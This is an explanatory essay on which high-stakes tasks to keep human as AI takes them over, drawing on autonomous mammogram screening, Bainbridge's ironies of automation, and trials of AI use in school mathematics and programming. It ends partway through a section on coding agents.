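# Which Tasks to Keep Human When AI Is Used in High-Stakes Work

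## Three reasons for keeping a task human

AI systems now carry out many tasks that trained people used to do alone, such as reading X-rays, writing software, driving cars and picking out military targets. Hospitals, airlines, companies and armies have to decide which tasks to hand over and which to keep human. Performance often settles the question, because a system that makes too many mistakes should not have the job. But some people want to keep certain tasks human even when an AI could do them about as well as a person, or better. They give three reasons. First, people build a skill by practising it, and they lose that practice when a machine takes over the task. Second, people who supervise a powerful tool need judgement of their own. Third, a person should answer for decisions that can lead to deaths.

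### A decision about mammograms

All three reasons bear on breast screening. Across Europe, radiologists read every screening mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) twice, though the Berlin company Vara estimates that about 97% turn out normal. On 2 September 2026 Vara announced that it had won European certification for a system that reports the clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist looking at them. At least one radiologist still reads each of the others. VI Partners' *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026), a notice from one of the company's investors, describes a monitoring programme that returns a clinic to full radiologist reading when its performance signals move outside set limits. No screening programme has to adopt the system. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* also points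 out that the largest published study behind the certificate tested radiologists reading with AI support, not the AI reading alone.

Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, told a panel in March 2026 that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment", according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace radiologists with AI*. He has also asked why hospitals there should not push for rules that let AI read scans without a radiologist. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, replied that AI-only reading "would immediately result in patient harm and death".

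Suhail's objection concerns competence. If it is correct, it is reason enough for the hospital to keep its radiologists for now. But the objection will no longer hold if the software improves enough, and it is hard to predict when that might happen. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, said in 2016 that AI would soon replace radiologists, but their number in the United States has grown since, according to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026).

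Even if the AI clears normal scans as accurately as a radiologist, the hospital's director could still hesitate to hand over the task, for three reasons. Trainees presumably learn what a cancer looks like partly by looking at many normal scans. The monitoring program falls back on radiologists, so enough of them must still be able to read the full volume of scans when that happens. And if the AI passes a cancer as normal, the patient may ask who decided that her scan was clear, and the hospital may have no one to name.

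Such arrangements are usually described by where the human stands relative to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in data, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act in a given case until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, it acts with nobody ready to approve or stop that case, as when Vara's system clears a mammogram. Usage varies because the phrase "human in the loop" has several origins. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to aviation, where the human prevents harm, to weapons, where the human authorises an attack, and to machine learning, where the human's feedback trains the system. Human approval can also amount to only nominal review, in which the person approving lacks the time, information, skill or authority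 to change the outcome.

### Skill

The argument from skill has three premises. People acquire a skill largely through productive struggle, meaning effort on problems somewhat beyond their current ability. An AI that supplies the answer removes that effort. And someone will need the skill later, when the AI is unavailable or its work needs checking.

The idea of productive struggle can be traced to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who described a "zone of proximal development" as the tasks a learner cannot yet do alone but can do with help from someone more expert. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, build a scheme for medical training on that idea. They call some tasks "non-negotiable", meaning that the trainee should work on them with a human expert and without AI, in some cases because automating them would hold back the trainee's development too much. Greengrass (2026),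 in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, notes that conditions that make learning effortful can also make it last, so good results with assistance are a poor guide to what a person has learned. Studies should instead measure unaided performance, which is how well someone does the task without AI, as experiments with school mathematics have done.

*Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) distinguishes deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling. Deskilling is the loss of a skill someone once had, as when a radiologist can no longer read mammograms well because the AI has been doing the reading. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because the AI was there from the start of training. Mis-skilling is learning the AI's errors as correct. For example, a trainee whose software keeps flagging some harmless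 feature may come to see it as suspicious. Researchers can detect deskilling by testing the same people before and after they use AI. Never-skilling is harder to detect because trainees have no earlier performance to compare against, so researchers have to compare them with other trainees.

The argument would fail if people who practised with AI later did just as well without it, which may be the case for some AI designs. A researcher quoted in JMIR, a journal of digital medicine, reports signs of improved skill where the AI requires effort from learners instead of giving them answers. For clinical trainees, the evidence of harm is limited. Monnerat, in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, describes never-skilling as a risk model that still lacks direct causal evidence. So the argument supports limiting when and how learners use AI more than it supports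 a ban. *Flight rules for clinical AI* proposes one such limit, holding back AI tools in clinical care until trainees have basic competence. Leaving the choice to learners looks unwise. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students in which 95–98% overestimated their own performance with simulated patients.

### Supervision

A hospital might accept all this and answer that its radiologists need only check the AI's output. For that to work, they must be able to tell when the output is wrong or out of place, and act on it. This ability can be called supervisory judgement. Those who argue from supervision say it depends on knowing the task well enough to do it. Their argument would fail if people who cannot do a task caught the AI's errors as often as people who can, or if even skilled reviewers did not reduce the error rate.

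Reviewers sometimes fail to correct errors. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's advice, or the absence of an alert, over other evidence. It leads to errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because no alert appeared, and errors of commission, where someone abandons a correct judgement because of wrong advice. Experiments have measured the effect in doctors, and it also occurs well outside medicine. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions a test at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object.

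Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that long use of AI wears down the vigilance and critical thinking that oversight requires. People who must approve one step after another stop paying close attention. Much of the paper's evidence on AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) is early. If the paper is right, the supervision argument is a reason to keep people practising the task, so that they can judge the AI's work, and also a reason to doubt that adding a supervisor makes the work much safer.

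### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why this kind of supervision tends to fail. She was writing about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

The argument begins with a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and automates as much of the work as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer did not know how to automate, which in practice means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

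Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. When experienced operators change a plant's output, they make few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new level. With a novice, it swings around the target. After a long spell of monitoring, an experienced operator may have become a novice again. Knowledge also fades, because people readily recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to an alarm has no time for this. Alarms also go off when something unusual has happened, so the operator needs more skill than average but has less because of the lack of practice.

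Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Studies of vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Alarms can replace continuous watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. More fundamentally, Bainbridge argued that if a plant uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough for a decision, the operator has no sound basis for overruling it and so has "an impossible task".

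This leads to the best-known of the ironies, that the most successful automated systems, those that rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in human training. The people monitoring plants in 1983 were relying on skills they had built up when they ran the plants by hand. Bainbridge reported a worry that later operators would have no such skills, which is the same problem as never-skilling.

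Bainbridge would leave some emergencies to automation. An automatic shutdown is enough where a plant can shut down simply and cheaply. Where failures unfold within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough, and if engineers cannot make a reliable one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. In slower emergencies, the operator needs a fallback skill, the ability to take over when the automation fails or is no longer there. Operators can maintain it by running the process by hand for a short period in each shift or by practicing on a simulator, though unforeseen faults cannot be simulated. Bainbridge's reasoning does not show how fast endoscopists or pilots lose a particular skill, which has to be measured.

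### Losses that did little harm

Plenty of people have given up mental arithmetic and map-reading, and little harm seems to have come of it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence for this objection. Two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved pupils' operational and problem-solving skills. Another, covering 57 studies and more than 400,000 older adults, linked technology use to a lower risk of cognitive impairment, although failing memory may also lead people to give up their devices. Plato attacked writing on similar grounds, but hardly anyone now thinks literacy weakened the mind. However, habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, and it declined more steeply over three years. This loss matters little for most of them because they nearly always have their phones.

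According to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, the calculator result depended on education systems adapting, so that pupils kept their core skills while teaching shifted towards higher-order reasoning. Generative AI might also break the pattern because it can compose thoughts, whereas earlier tools took over storage and calculation and left the composing to the person. Margondai and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis with early and limited support, which seems fair.

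Set beside Bainbridge's plants, these cases suggest when the loss of a skill is harmless:

- The tool is there whenever the need arises, or the work can safely stop until it returns.
- Its errors are very rare, or they show themselves in time for someone to correct them.
- An error that nobody notices cannot by itself do serious damage.
- Nobody needs the skill as a foundation for another one that people must keep.

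The points about errors adapt properties that Greengrass takes from earlier work: detectability, correctability and non-criticality. A pocket calculator in everyday use comes close to meeting all of them. In medicine, too, the newsletter samirgrovermd argues that insisting on doing a task by hand is inefficient where a safe, regulated automated solution exists, and that the profession must decide which skills to let go and which to keep at a baseline level for safety.

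Clearing normal mammograms fits the list less well. Screening can wait a day if the software goes down. But a cancer that the AI misses may go undetected until much later, when the harm can be grave, and reading normal scans may help radiologists learn to read suspicious ones. These concerns don't prove that a radiologist must read every scan, because radiologists miss cancers too, and a hospital could maintain their skill by regularly giving them a sample to read without AI.

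Skill and supervision are instrumental reasons for keeping a task human, meaning that the human's work matters for what it produces, such as fewer errors or someone able to step in. Both reasons weaken as the AI becomes more reliable and more constantly available. If the AI never failed and was always available, neither would give a hospital much reason to keep a radiologist on normal scans.

### Responsibility

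Responsibility is a partly different reason for keeping a task human. Its proponents argue that when a decision could lead to someone's death, somebody must be open to questions, blame and punishment for it. They hold that a machine cannot fill this role, and that the person who does must really have made the decision, with the understanding and power to decide otherwise. Philosophers call the absence of such a person a responsibility gap, and have discussed it most in connection with weapons.

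Some of this is again instrumental. People who will have to answer for a decision may take more care over it, and victims know where to seek redress. Evidence could count against that part, for instance by showing that holding manufacturers liable produces as much care and redress. It could also show that the human signature mainly gives institutions someone to blame, which is more likely when review is nominal. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision.

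The remaining arguments do not depend on results. Someone may hold that a patient or an enemy soldier is owed a decision by a being that understands what a death is, or that a society should govern itself even when it governs badly. Evidence that a machine is more accurate does not refute either view. But if the machine makes fewer fatal mistakes, more people will die when a human keeps the task, and a defender has to say how many extra deaths would be too many. Even Bainbridge, an engineering psychologist, acknowledged that efficiency is not the only criterion, since the public will not accept high-risk systems in which humans have no part.

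Leaders of AI companies argued publicly in November 2026 about handing authority to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and elsewhere that people will want to stay in charge of many things even if they decide worse. Alexandr Wang of Meta had already written against a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called the prospect a "terrible idea". Amodei replied in a post the same day that it was absurd to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, and distinguished AI governing society, which he opposes, from AI completing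 a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report, according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. His reason for opposing AI government was non-instrumental. In the post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces at length, he writes that society should not trade away legitimacy or self-determination for autocracy, even if autocracy made better decisions. He applies this argument to government but not to driving or drug design. It is harder to say whether it applies to a decision about one patient's treatment or one military target.

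## Practising mathematics with an AI that gives answers

Teachers set practice problems in mathematics so that pupils learn by solving them. Nobody needs the answers, which many textbooks list at the back. An AI that supplies them saves no useful work, so school mathematics is a fairly clean test of whether pupils still gain the skill without productive struggle. Researchers can let some pupils practise with an AI, withdraw it, and give everyone the same test.

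### A trial in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports a study of pupils practising mathematics with AI at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published it in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11, from about fifty classes, took part in four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils worked through practice problems, and then they sat an exam with books and laptops closed. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. Both the practice and the exam counted towards the pupils' grades, so they had a reason to try.

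The groups differed only in how they practised. The control classes had their textbooks and notes. A second set of classes also had GPT Base, a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4, prompted with the problem and an instruction to help the pupil solve it. The remaining classes had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with a longer prompt containing the correct solution, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints without giving away the answer. The school assigns pupils to ordinary classes at random, and the researchers left the honours classes out of the main analysis, so the groups should have been alike at the start.

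During practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group, and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the control group averaged 0.32 out of 1. The GPT Base pupils scored 0.054 (17%) lower, and the GPT Tutor pupils scored 0.004 lower, which is no detectable difference. So the hints in GPT Tutor avoided the harm, but pupils who used it learned no more than pupils with a textbook, even though they had scored more than twice as high in practice.

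Pupils with GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better. Both groups were wrong, so a school that asked its pupils whether the software helped would have been misled about both versions.

The AI's wrong answers seem to explain little of the harm that practising with GPT Base did to pupils' exam results, so today's far more accurate models may not be harmless. GPT Base, which ran on GPT-4, did make many mistakes. When Bastani and colleagues sent it the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it answered correctly only 51% of the time. But the exam problems matched the practice problems, and if wrong answers had misled the pupils, the harm should have been greatest on exam problems whose practice versions the AI usually got wrong. Errors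 of reasoning, which were far more common than arithmetic slips, lowered practice scores but made no measurable difference in the exam. Arithmetic slips may have done a little harm there. The researchers concluded that pupils had mostly used the chatbot as a "crutch" and skipped the thinking.

Unlike the other chatbot, GPT Tutor withheld answers and had the correct solutions and the teachers' advice, so the trial cannot show which of these differences protected its users. The exam also came straight after the practice, so the trial could not measure what pupils remembered a month later.

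### Fractions with a more accurate AI

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, largely dealt with the accuracy problem by using GPT-5 and giving it the correct solution to each problem in advance. They recruited 1,222 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, for three experiments lasting about 15 minutes each.

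In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, from simple sums to three-step calculations. The AI group could use an assistant on the first 12 problems and get a solution by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning for the last three problems, which served as the test. The control group did all 15 without it. Anyone who gave a wrong answer saw the correct one. Participants could skip problems, and because wrong answers carried no penalty, the researchers took skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying. On the test, the AI group solved 57% of the problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

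Part of that gap probably came from how the researchers chose whom to count. To exclude people who could not do fractions at all, they dropped anyone who had solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems. But people in the AI group who could not do fractions could pass by copying the assistant's answers, while similar people in the control group would fail. Together with a simple attention check, the rule removed 6 of the 191 people in the AI group and 43 of the 163 in the control group, so the control group had lost many of its weakest members before the comparison began.

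Liu and colleagues point out this flaw and designed the second experiment to fix it. Its 667 participants first solved three easy fraction problems without help, and this time the researchers used the pretest to exclude 41 people from each group. They also gave the control group a side panel of worked solutions that everyone had already seen, then removed it before the test, in case the sudden change of screen had disturbed the AI group in the first experiment. The AI group solved 71% of the test problems and the control group 77%. The 6-point gap is statistically significant but much smaller than the earlier 17 points. The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the control group 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

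The third and smallest experiment, with 168 people after exclusions, replaced fractions with reading questions like those in the SAT, an American college entrance test. The AI group answered 76% of the test questions correctly, compared with 89% for the control group, and skipped 8%, compared with 1%. The three experiments therefore give fairly consistent evidence that unaided performance fell, but weaker evidence that people gave up sooner, at least for mathematics.

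It would be a stretch to call this deskilling, since adults do not forget fractions in ten minutes. The control group had had more practice, and one of the three test problems was identical to one they had already worked through by hand. Motivation may also have mattered, since the pay did not depend on correct answers and people who had just watched an AI do the work may have seen little point in continuing. But low stakes cannot be the whole explanation, because the Turkish pupils also did worse, and their exam counted towards their grades. Neither study shows how long the loss lasts.

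### Asking for answers and asking for hints

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used the assistant. The loss was concentrated among those who had mainly asked for answers.

| Use of the AI in the second experiment | People | Test problems solved | Test problems skipped | Change in solve rate since the pretest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 0.65 | 0.13 | −0.11 |
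| For hints or clarification | 82 | 0.76 | 0.05 | +0.05 |
| Not at all | 37 | 0.89 | 0.07 | +0.11 |
| Control group, without AI | 277 | 0.77 | 0.07 | +0.01 |

People who asked for hints did about as well as the control group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this result doesn't establish that hints are safer than answers. Those who asked for answers may have been less interested in the task from the start, and would then have done worse on the test whatever help the AI offered. The four groups' similar pretest scores are evidence against this explanation, but the pretest had three easy problems, so it was a poor measure of patience with hard ones.

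The results for people who ignored the AI give some support to the worry. They practised much as the control group did, yet they solved 0.89 of the test problems, compared with the control group's 0.77. The AI can hardly have taught them anything, so they were probably more able or more determined to begin with. People who chose to ask for answers may also have been different from the start. An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning people to an assistant that gives answers or one that gives only hints.

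### Why effort teaches, and when it does not

Psychologists had reasons to expect these losses long before chatbots. Elizabeth and Robert Bjork use the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice slower and less successful but improve what people remember later. Examples are spreading practice over several days, mixing different kinds of problem, and recalling a method from memory instead of rereading it. Recalling something makes it easier to recall again. Mixed practice also makes learners choose a method. A pupil working on a fraction problem has to decide whether to look for a common denominator or turn the second fraction upside down. A pupil who just asks the AI for the answer doesn't practise making that decision.

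In *Productive Failure in Learning Math* (2014), Manu Kapur had some pupils attempt problems on a new concept before being taught it, while others heard the explanation first. Both groups learned the procedure well, but the pupils who had tried first, mostly without success, understood the concept better and could apply it to unfamiliar problems. A likely reason is that a failed attempt shows pupils what they are missing, so they know what to look for in the explanation.

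In Kapur's design, pupils do eventually get an explanation, and struggle without one may teach very little. The Bjorks also warn that a difficulty is desirable only if the learner knows enough to respond to it. A pupil who has never heard of a common denominator will not discover it just by looking at two thirds plus a quarter. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, those who practised mathematics without help improved by 1.85%, while those given hints by ChatGPT improved by 17%. The fraction experiments avoided this problem because the control group saw the right answer after every mistake.

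Students can also put effort into work that doesn't help them learn. In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University published an update of their review of research on generative AI in education. It includes a trial by Cao and colleagues with 199 American college students. Some students immediately received the correct answer and an explanation, while others first got encouragement, prompts and hints. The second group reported more mental effort and scored lower on the later test. Working out what a hint means is hard, but it may not teach students anything. This result also counts against concluding from the Turkish trial that a good tutor must always withhold the answer.

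### Trials in which AI tutoring helped

In some trials, pupils did learn more with an AI. The largest clear gain in mathematics that Walker and colleagues describe comes from Sierra Leone, where Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI worked with 1,423 pupils in grades 7 and 8. For eight weeks, teachers used Google's Guided Learning tool in half of their mathematics lessons. Pupils worked in pairs towards goals set by the teacher, and the class discussed the work together. Their scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations compared with ordinary lessons, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Pupils who were already stronger gained more. Google was evaluating its own product. The trial also tested the tool together with the lesson plan, so some of the gain may be due to the teachers.

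In an earlier British trial, 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 got help from either human tutors or an AI, with a human tutor checking each AI message before the pupil saw it. The AI group did at least as well as the other group, and better on new topics. Because a human was in the loop for every message, the result is little evidence of how well the same AI would work alone.

A much bigger American trial was less encouraging. Oreopoulos and colleagues added an AI tutor, which gave hints and explanations, to a mathematics platform used by 6,997 pupils in grades 6 to 8. The tutor slowed practice and did not improve overall performance on a delayed test. It helped on one practised item, and only where pupils had to answer three questions correctly in a row before moving on.

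An ordinary chatbot does not always harm learning. Contractor and Reyes let some of 211 American undergraduates use generative AI while they learned an unfamiliar technical subject and wrote an essay about it. Those students scored higher on a knowledge test, both immediately and a week later without AI. The gains lasted better among students who had used AI for explanations than among those who had used it to draft the essay, though again the students had chosen how to use it. Students new to a subject may need explanations most, whereas the Turkish pupils were practising something a teacher had just reviewed. That difference could partly explain why the trials' results differ, though nobody has tested this directly.

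Walker and colleagues cautiously conclude that AI seems to do more for learning when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, but that neither use helps or harms consistently. Of the 1,686 papers in their database, 52 met their standard for strong causal evidence. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) understated the amount of research by reporting that only 52 had tested the effect of specific interventions. In the latest batch of 868 papers alone, 201 were randomised trials or close substitutes, and 32 of those met the standard. The evidence is especially thin for schools, as only 10 of the 52 studies involved American pupils or teachers below college level. None of the 52 shows whether gains last beyond the short term.

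Other summaries are more positive but less reliable. According to The Hechinger Report's *An audit finds serious flaws in research on AI in education*, researchers have published 39 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and all of them report benefits from AI in education. Patrick O'Neill of Ivy Tech Community College examined 14 of them and found that every one failed basic standards (Sawchuk, 2026, *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess*). One of the pooled studies compared nursing students who had three hours a week with an instructor using AI to students who had no sessions at all.

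### New York and Los Angeles shut the chatbots out

The two largest school districts in the United States acted before better studies were available. On 2 September 2026 New York City announced a one-year ban on "all software that uses student-facing generative AI" up to the eighth grade, when pupils are about 14, according to The Korea Times' *AI banned for elementary, middle school students in NYC* (2026). The mayor, Zohran Mamdani, gave a version of the argument from skill, saying that children need to "wrestle with tough problems on their own", as quoted in ConsumerAffairs' *New York City is putting the brakes on AI*. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons. Education Week's *New York Restricts AI in Elementary and Middle Schools* (2026) mentions exceptions for some pupils in special education and some learning English.

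On the same day, it emerged that Los Angeles had blocked generative AI for pupils of every age, though only on the district's own devices. Administrators imposed the block without a school board vote, and board members learned of it at a committee meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD adopts moratorium on student AI use* (2026). Both cities had also blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 and relaxed those blocks within months (Mills Rodrigo, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, 2026).

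The trials support keeping answer-giving chatbots out of practice sessions, but they give less support to banning every tool that uses generative AI. New York's ban includes grades 6 to 8. Pupils in Sierra Leone gained in grades 7 and 8, and the American mathematics tutor made little difference either way in grades 6 to 8. There is some evidence of harm at about this age, but it also comes from an AI that could do the task for pupils. EdexLive's *Stanford University review questions AI's role in student learning* describes an experiment in which Brazilian middle-school pupils used AI for a creative task. They lost their advantage when the researchers withdrew the AI, and the heaviest users then did worse than pupils who had never had it.

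A ban at school also doesn't cover work done elsewhere, where pupils can most easily get answers from AI. In a 2025 survey cited in Barnard, Fesler and Loeb's *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, 54% of American middle and high school students said they used AI for school. Rismanchian and colleagues studied 3.2 million interactions on a mathematics platform before and after the release of ChatGPT. After the release, older students working unsupervised began to spend less time on problems they could easily paste into a chatbot than on problems built around graphs. On supervised tests, their odds of answering the easily pasted problems correctly fell by about 25% relative to the graph problems. La Opinión's *LAUSD prohíbe uso de inteligencia artificial en las aulas* (2026) reports that Kelly Gonez, a member of the Los Angeles school board, acknowledged gaps in the policy on AI use away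 from district devices. Schools could partly close those gaps by moving more practice into the classroom, where a teacher can see whether pupils are doing the work themselves.

Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education nonprofit Digital Promise, objects that better-off children will learn to use AI at home while poor children fall behind. One trial in the Stanford review partly supports him, since it found that students who were better at working with AI learned more from it. But a child with an unrestricted chatbot at home may also copy its answers, and the Turkish evidence suggests that child would learn less mathematics.

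A delay is easier to defend than a permanent ban, though these trials did not compare pupils who started using AI at different ages. The best argument for a delay is that pupils need some skills to learn others. Liu and colleagues accept that a machine can do fractions, but point out that pupils who never master them will struggle with algebra. This argument supports delaying AI until a pupil has the skill, rather than until a set age. A 16-year-old who cannot add fractions still needs the practice, even though a 12-year-old who can reliably add them alone loses little by letting software do so as part of a harder problem.

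Susanna Loeb, who co-wrote the Stanford review, told Meltzer in *AI tools might help teachers. Students?* that districts unwilling to redesign classwork and homework around AI should not use it. Other districts could reasonably try a different tool, provided they check how pupils do without it. New York is trying one in its high schools. Edia, one of the city's five pilot programmes, coaches pupils through mathematics step by step and asks them to explain their reasoning. Pupils use it for at most 20 minutes a week, supervised by a teacher. It resembles GPT Tutor, whose users did far better in practice but no better in the exam, so the city will need to test pupils with the software switched off.

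## Programmers learning and reviewing code with AI

Junior programmers, unlike pupils doing practice problems, write code that their employer needs. Keeping AI away from them so that they learn therefore means giving up some output, at least in the short run. Programmers also keep learning long after college because new tools keep appearing, and they learn many of these tools by using them on real tasks. If an AI does those tasks, the company gets working code but may end up with programmers who cannot tell when the code is wrong.

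### An hour with an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 programmers who used Python every week and had tried AI coding tools. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells such tools, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there. None of the participants had used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for asynchronous programming, which lets a program do other work while it waits for something slow, such as a network reply.

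Participants had 35 minutes for two tasks: writing a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and writing a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone received written instructions and could search the web. A random half also had a chat assistant running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, worth 27 points, without AI. It covered finding bugs, reading code and understanding Trio's concepts. The researchers left out questions on writing code because a programmer can easily fix syntax errors with a search or an AI query. Participants knew a quiz was coming, but the researchers told them to work as fast as they could.

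The AI group scored 4.15 points lower, a gap of 0.738 standard deviations that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.01). That is about 15% of the available points, although the paper reports 17%, and Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). But all 26 people in the AI group completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

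The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it needs confirming. If it is confirmed, it is a problem for companies that want people to supervise AI-written code, because working out why code fails is a large part of that job.

### What people learn from their own errors

The researchers think the control group, which worked without AI, learned more because its members ran into errors and had to fix them. The median participant ran into three errors without AI and one with it. Of the 12 people who finished both tasks without an error, only two were in the control group.

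Some of these errors involved what the quiz tested. In asynchronous Python, calling a function that can pause does not run it unless the programmer writes "await" in front of the call. Someone who forgets gets a warning that the function was never awaited, and has to work out what that means and why nothing happened. The assistant's users met far fewer errors of this kind, so they had fewer occasions to work this out.

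This explanation is plausible and resembles Kapur's for why failed attempts help pupils in mathematics. But Shen and Tamkin did not test it directly, since they did not vary the number of errors on its own. The control group also spent more time actively coding. Time and effort alone probably don't explain the gap, because people who retyped the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it.

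### Six ways of using the assistant

By watching screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of the 26 AI users into six patterns.

| Pattern | What people did | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Hybrid code and explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
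| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Delegation | Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Progressive reliance | Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Iterative debugging | Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

Weighted by group size, the 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, close to the control group's score, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged 33%. These averages don't by themselves show that AI does no harm to people who ask for explanations.

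The groups are far too small for that. The 86% comes from two people, and no group had more than seven. People also chose how to use the assistant, as in Liu and colleagues' fraction experiments, so the groups may have differed from the start. Anthropic therefore doesn't claim that the patterns caused the scores.

Still, the difference between two of the groups fits the explanation about errors. The people who asked only about concepts met many errors and fixed them alone. The iterative debuggers took their problems to the assistant, and they were the slowest group and had the lowest scores. Generating code first and asking about it afterwards, as two people did, may be another way to learn.

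### How far the result reaches

Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years. The control group scored higher at every level of experience. The trial therefore shows what can happen when people who already program start using an unfamiliar tool. It provides little evidence about beginners, and it does not show deskilling, because no participant knew Trio beforehand. Researchers have separately measured loss of skill in experienced professionals, in a study of endoscopists.

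The session took about an hour, and the quiz followed immediately. GPT-4o is now an old model, but it could solve both tasks, so a better one would probably not have helped these participants learn more. The chat window may matter more than the model. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes composing their questions, which slowed them down but also made them think about the problem. A coding agent, which edits the files itself, requires less such thinking, and Shen and Tamkin expect it to harm learning more.

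Later experiments with other tasks have had mixed results. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) gave 55 Australian computer science students three short problems in the language C. Students with ChatGPT scored 89% on the code, compared with 69% for students who had only a web search with its AI features off. On a quiz straight afterwards, the ChatGPT group recalled less, scoring 41% to the other group's 53%. Two days later, the scores were 39% and 52%. Part of the gap may reflect time spent, since the ChatGPT users worked on the problems for 16 minutes and the others for 24. The quiz also asked about details of the students' own solutions, and forgetting those is less serious than being unable to program.

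Bergh and Vassar cite an earlier experiment in which AI helped beginners write better Python but made no significant difference to what they retained, either immediately or a week later. *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao and Shihab, 2025) found that the AI assistant GitHub Copilot improved students' performance when they worked on existing code, but not their understanding. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports no difference in how well people understood code with and without AI, but most scored near the maximum, so the test could not have shown a benefit on harder code. People using AI also reacted about 11% more slowly to a signal during the task, a sign of heavier mental load.

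### Coding agents

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of test that Shen and Tamkin had called for. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses with a five-by-five board and two symbols per turn. Half had an agent that edited their files directly. The rest had a deliberately limited chatbot that could not see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

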